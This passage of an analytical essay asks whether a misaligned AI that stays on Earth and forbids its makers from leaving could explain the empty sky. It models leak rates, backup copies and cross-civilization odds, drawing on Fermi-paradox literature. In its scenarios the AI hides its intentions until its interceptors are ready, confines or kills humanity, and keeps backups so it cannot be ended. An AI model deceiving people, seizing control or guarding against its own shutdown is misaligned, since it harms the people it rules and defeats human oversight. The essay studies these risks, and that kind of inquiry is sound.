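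A ban could also cause a rush to leave before it takes effect. Suppose people have been launching one ship every ten years on average, each with a 20% chance of founding a lasting lineage. If the AI closes the border without warning ten years from now, the chance that a lineage has already left is about 18%. If people learn of the plan and launch fifty ships in a hurry, each with only a 5% chance, the figure rises to 92%. The AI therefore has good reason to hide its intentions until its interceptors are ready.

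Even after the border closes, a ban could give people a common cause. Shkurko notes that political conflict drove the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme because it concentrated resources and kept people committed to goals beyond their private interests. Resentment of the AI might drive a secret starship project in the same way, although people under a powerful AI would have few resources to concentrate.

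The AI could also break down or shut down. If it does so while people can still leave, the leak fraction returns to one and a lineage will probably depart within a few years. The yearly chance that the AI ends must therefore be added to the rate of leaks. If that chance is one in 100 million, the expected number of failures over a billion years is ten, so the AI almost certainly won't last that long. Keeping the risk over that period near 1% requires a yearly chance of about 10^-11.

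Backup copies would reduce the chance of losing the AI. If it has five copies that fail independently, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given year, and it replaces any that fail, the chance of losing all five in the same year is 10^-15, or about one in a million over a billion years. But Sandberg and Armstrong expect the main danger in practice to come from causes that affect all the copies at once, including errors in the system that replaces them. A shared cause with a yearly chance of one in a billion gives a 63% chance of losing every copy within a billion years, however many there are.

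Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, are more optimistic about such long times. They argue that advanced AI would make it possible to preserve detailed goals perfectly and build institutions that would very probably pursue those goals competently for millions and plausibly trillions of years. If so, a failure rate of 10^-11 may be achievable. But a misaligned AI would start with any faults its makers had missed, and would have to find and repair them before it could become such an institution.

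By protecting people, an AI can lengthen the time it has to keep them from leaving Earth. A civilization with a 0.1% chance of dying out each year has almost no chance of lasting 10,000 years, so a police force that works for 10,000 years will probably outlast everyone it has to stop. But if an AI protects people from war, disease and famine for a billion years, it has to stop them from leaving for that whole time.

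### From one planet to many

Confinement can explain why the rest of the sky looks empty only if it works for nearly every civilization that builds AI, so even perfect confinement on Earth would not be enough. Suppose 1,000 civilizations are close enough that astronomers would have seen an expansion from any of them by now, and each has had an independent 1% chance of letting one start. The chance that no expansion has started is 0.99^1000, or about 0.004%.

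| Number of civilizations | Chance of silence if each has a 1% chance of expansion | Chance of expansion per civilization that gives an even chance of silence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.07% |
| 100,000 | Practically zero | 0.0007% |

In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord raise the same difficulty for theories that civilizations hide or destroy themselves. A mechanism that removes 99% of them would do little to explain the silence. One commenter on Raiden's post insisted that any solution must work in every case, and doubted that 100,000 AIs could all fail before one of them built a replicator. Raiden answered that a solution need only work often enough to make the silence unsurprising. Raiden is right about the logic, but with 100,000 civilizations the two standards differ little. For an even chance of silence,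 each civilization's chance of expanding can be no more than about 1 in 144,000.

The chance of expansion depends on how many civilizations end up under a home-bound AI, as well as on how reliable that AI is. Suppose 99% of civilizations end up under one that confines everyone perfectly. The remaining 1% might have built an AI that shares their values and helps them travel, or never built a powerful AI. If half of that 1% expand, then one civilization in 200 expands, and the chance that none of 1,000 civilizations expands is only 0.7%.

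Hanson and colleagues set much stricter limits. They call a civilization loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it controls, and quiet otherwise. A home-bound AI that confines everyone keeps its civilization quiet. Hanson and colleagues assume that loud civilizations develop from quiet ones within about ten million years, and that each quiet civilization has the same independent chance of becoming loud. They then ask how small that chance must be for quiet civilizations to be common enough to find.

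Under the middle estimate of how the birth rate of civilizations rises over time, we should expect even one other quiet civilization in this galaxy's past only if fewer than one in 10,000 turn loud. If civilizations last a million years, we should expect one to be active in the galaxy today only if fewer than one in ten million turn loud. Home-bound AIs might last much longer, which would raise the second limit toward the first.

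In the leak model, with one attempt a year and a leak fraction of one in a million, 86% of confined civilizations would turn loud within ten million years. Meeting the first limit, one in 10,000, requires a leak fraction of 5 × 10^-11, the same as for a 1% risk over a billion years. Hanson and colleagues leave out civilizations that turn loud after ten million years, and including them would make the limit even harder to meet.

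Their theory also offers another reason why the sky could look empty. It tries to explain why humanity seems to have appeared early, given that 95% of stars will outlast the Sun and the chance of advanced life on a planet should rise steeply with time. According to the theory, loud civilizations will soon fill the universe, so a civilization like humanity can only appear before then. Loud civilizations already control an estimated 40 to 50% of the universe's volume, but astronomers don't see them because they expand at more than half the speed of light. In most places where their expansion would be visible, it would already have arrived and prevented a civilization like humanity from developing.

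If this is right, we can't conclude from the empty sky that no civilization expands. Loud civilizations would still be very rare, since each would eventually control 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. Home-bound AIs might help explain why so few civilizations become loud, but the difficulty of evolving intelligent life might explain it equally well.

### Odds that every civilization shares

Nobody knows a civilization's chance of expansion, though we have so far treated it as a known number that applies to each civilization independently. Much of it may depend on causes that are the same everywhere, such as how hard it is to hide a launch or make a reliable guard. Uncertainty about a shared chance makes silence much more likely than we would estimate from the average chance alone.

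| Belief about the chance that applies to every civilization | Average chance | Chance of silence from 1,000 civilizations |
|---|---|---|
| It is exactly 1% | 1% | 0.004% |
| Every value from 0 to 2% is equally likely | 1% | 5% |
| It is 0 with 90% probability and 10% otherwise | 1% | 90% |
| It lies between one in 10 billion and 1, with every factor of ten equally likely | 4% | 67% |

The average is misleading because it comes mostly from cases in which confinement works badly. Those cases produce many expansions, but the extra ones make almost no difference to the chance of silence, which is already close to zero. When confinement works almost perfectly, everyone is silent together. The same effect appears on a single planet when an AI is unsure whether its policing has a flaw.

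To illustrate this effect, Sandberg and colleagues imagine that the chance of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine factors, each of which could lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If every factor has its average value of 0.1, the chance per star is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 civilizations on average, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10^-44. If the factors are instead drawn at random from the whole range, the chance of an empty galaxy is 21%.

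This supports the idea of a home-bound AI less than it might seem to, because civilizations may be rare, in which case AI isn't needed to explain the silence. Imagine someone who gives a 10% probability to no other civilizations being near enough to see, 1% to 1,000 civilizations that some common cause confines, and 89% to 1,000 civilizations that each have an independent 1% chance of expanding. After finding the sky empty, this person should give about 91% to the first possibility, 9% to the second, and almost nothing to the third. The silence makes confinement about nine times as likely as before, but rarity remains ten times as likely as confinement.

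The self-indication assumption, which Katja Grace used in her argument about AI, would reverse this result. It favours hypotheses with more observers in humanity's position, so the possibility of 1,000 confined civilizations gets about 1,000 times as much weight, giving it a probability of about 99%. Hanson and colleagues also point out that this assumption favours a high ratio of quiet civilizations to loud ones. But it equally favours any other obstacle that stops civilizations only after they reach humanity's stage, such as a common disaster unrelated to AI.

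Finding life elsewhere might help decide between rarity and confinement. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (Verendel and Häggström, 2015) uses N for the number of planets that could support life, p for the chance that such a planet reaches humanity's stage, and q for the chance that its civilization then becomes visible across the universe. The lack of visible civilizations suggests that Npq is at most about 1. N may be around 10^22, so p and q cannot both be large.

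Verendel and Häggström found that if the early and late chances are independent, discovering even primitive life elsewhere lowers the estimate of q, which would make a later obstacle such as confinement more likely. If some universes are better than others at producing complex things of every kind, the chances rise and fall together, and the same discovery can raise the estimate of q. They consider their version of this second assumption too extreme, but it shows that the discovery alone would not establish that a later obstacle is likely.

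### What remains of the visibility objection

The visibility objection doesn't show that AI can't be the Great Filter, because a misaligned AI could stay at home and keep everything else there too. But it still rules out most ways AI could be the Great Filter. Expansion still happens if the AI is indifferent to departures, fails to stop one attempt in a million, or sends out visible settlers with guards.

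This also affects an argument that depends on the objection. In *When two existential risks are better than one*, Miller (2018) treats unfriendly AI and the Great Filter as two dangers that humanity cannot both face. Convincing evidence of both might therefore be better news than convincing evidence of only one. For example, suppose a method of assessing risks either identifies exactly the real dangers or flags everything as dangerous. If it flags only AI, the danger is real. But if it flags both, it must be faulty, because both dangers cannot be real, and its result is no evidence that AI is dangerous.

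A home-bound AI that killed everyone and left nothing able to depart from Earth would be both dangers, so both warnings could be correct, and taken together they would not be reassuring. How far Miller's reasoning still holds depends on how many misaligned AIs would be like this.

Home-bound AIs can explain the silence of many civilizations only if something prevents expansion almost perfectly in all of them. One possibility is that every such AI fears that any settlers could build a rival superintelligence, so AIs with very different goals might all adopt the same strict ban on settlement. This explanation is better than assuming that they all happen to prefer empty space. Shkurko finds it fantastically implausible that every civilization would have the same motives, given how widely human motives vary. But this fear justifies a ban only for AIs with something lasting to protect. If one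 AI in a hundred cares only about the next century and lets people leave afterwards, 1,000 civilizations will probably include about ten such AIs.

A physical limit that stopped every starship would be a more reliable common cause, but the sky would then be just as empty without AI.

The better reply is that no makers survive to leave. If misaligned AIs usually kill their makers and then shut down, or continue a task at home that needs no distant machines, each civilization has to survive a short period of danger rather than a billion years of attempts. A commenter on Raiden's post said this requires the AI to kill its makers efficiently, to not spread, and to do both almost every time anyone builds one. The commenter saw no good argument for any of these three requirements. There is some reason to expect the first, since killing people would protect the AI from any rivals they might build.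 The second is harder to justify, because the threat of rivals also gives the AI a reason to watch the sky and build defences.

Civilizations would also have to keep building such AIs. Another commenter argued that the filter is more likely to be something nobody fears, because some civilizations would avoid a danger they recognized. For instance, a single long-lived ruler might forbid AI research for a thousand years. Raiden replied that nearly every civilization might accept the same persuasive but mistaken proof that its AI was safe.

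A hidden error in mathematics would be a common cause of the right kind, because it could mislead everyone who relied on it. The error would also have to produce AIs that killed their makers and left nothing behind that could spread. With 1,000 civilizations, an even chance of silence requires that each have no more than about a one in 1,400 chance of being an exception.
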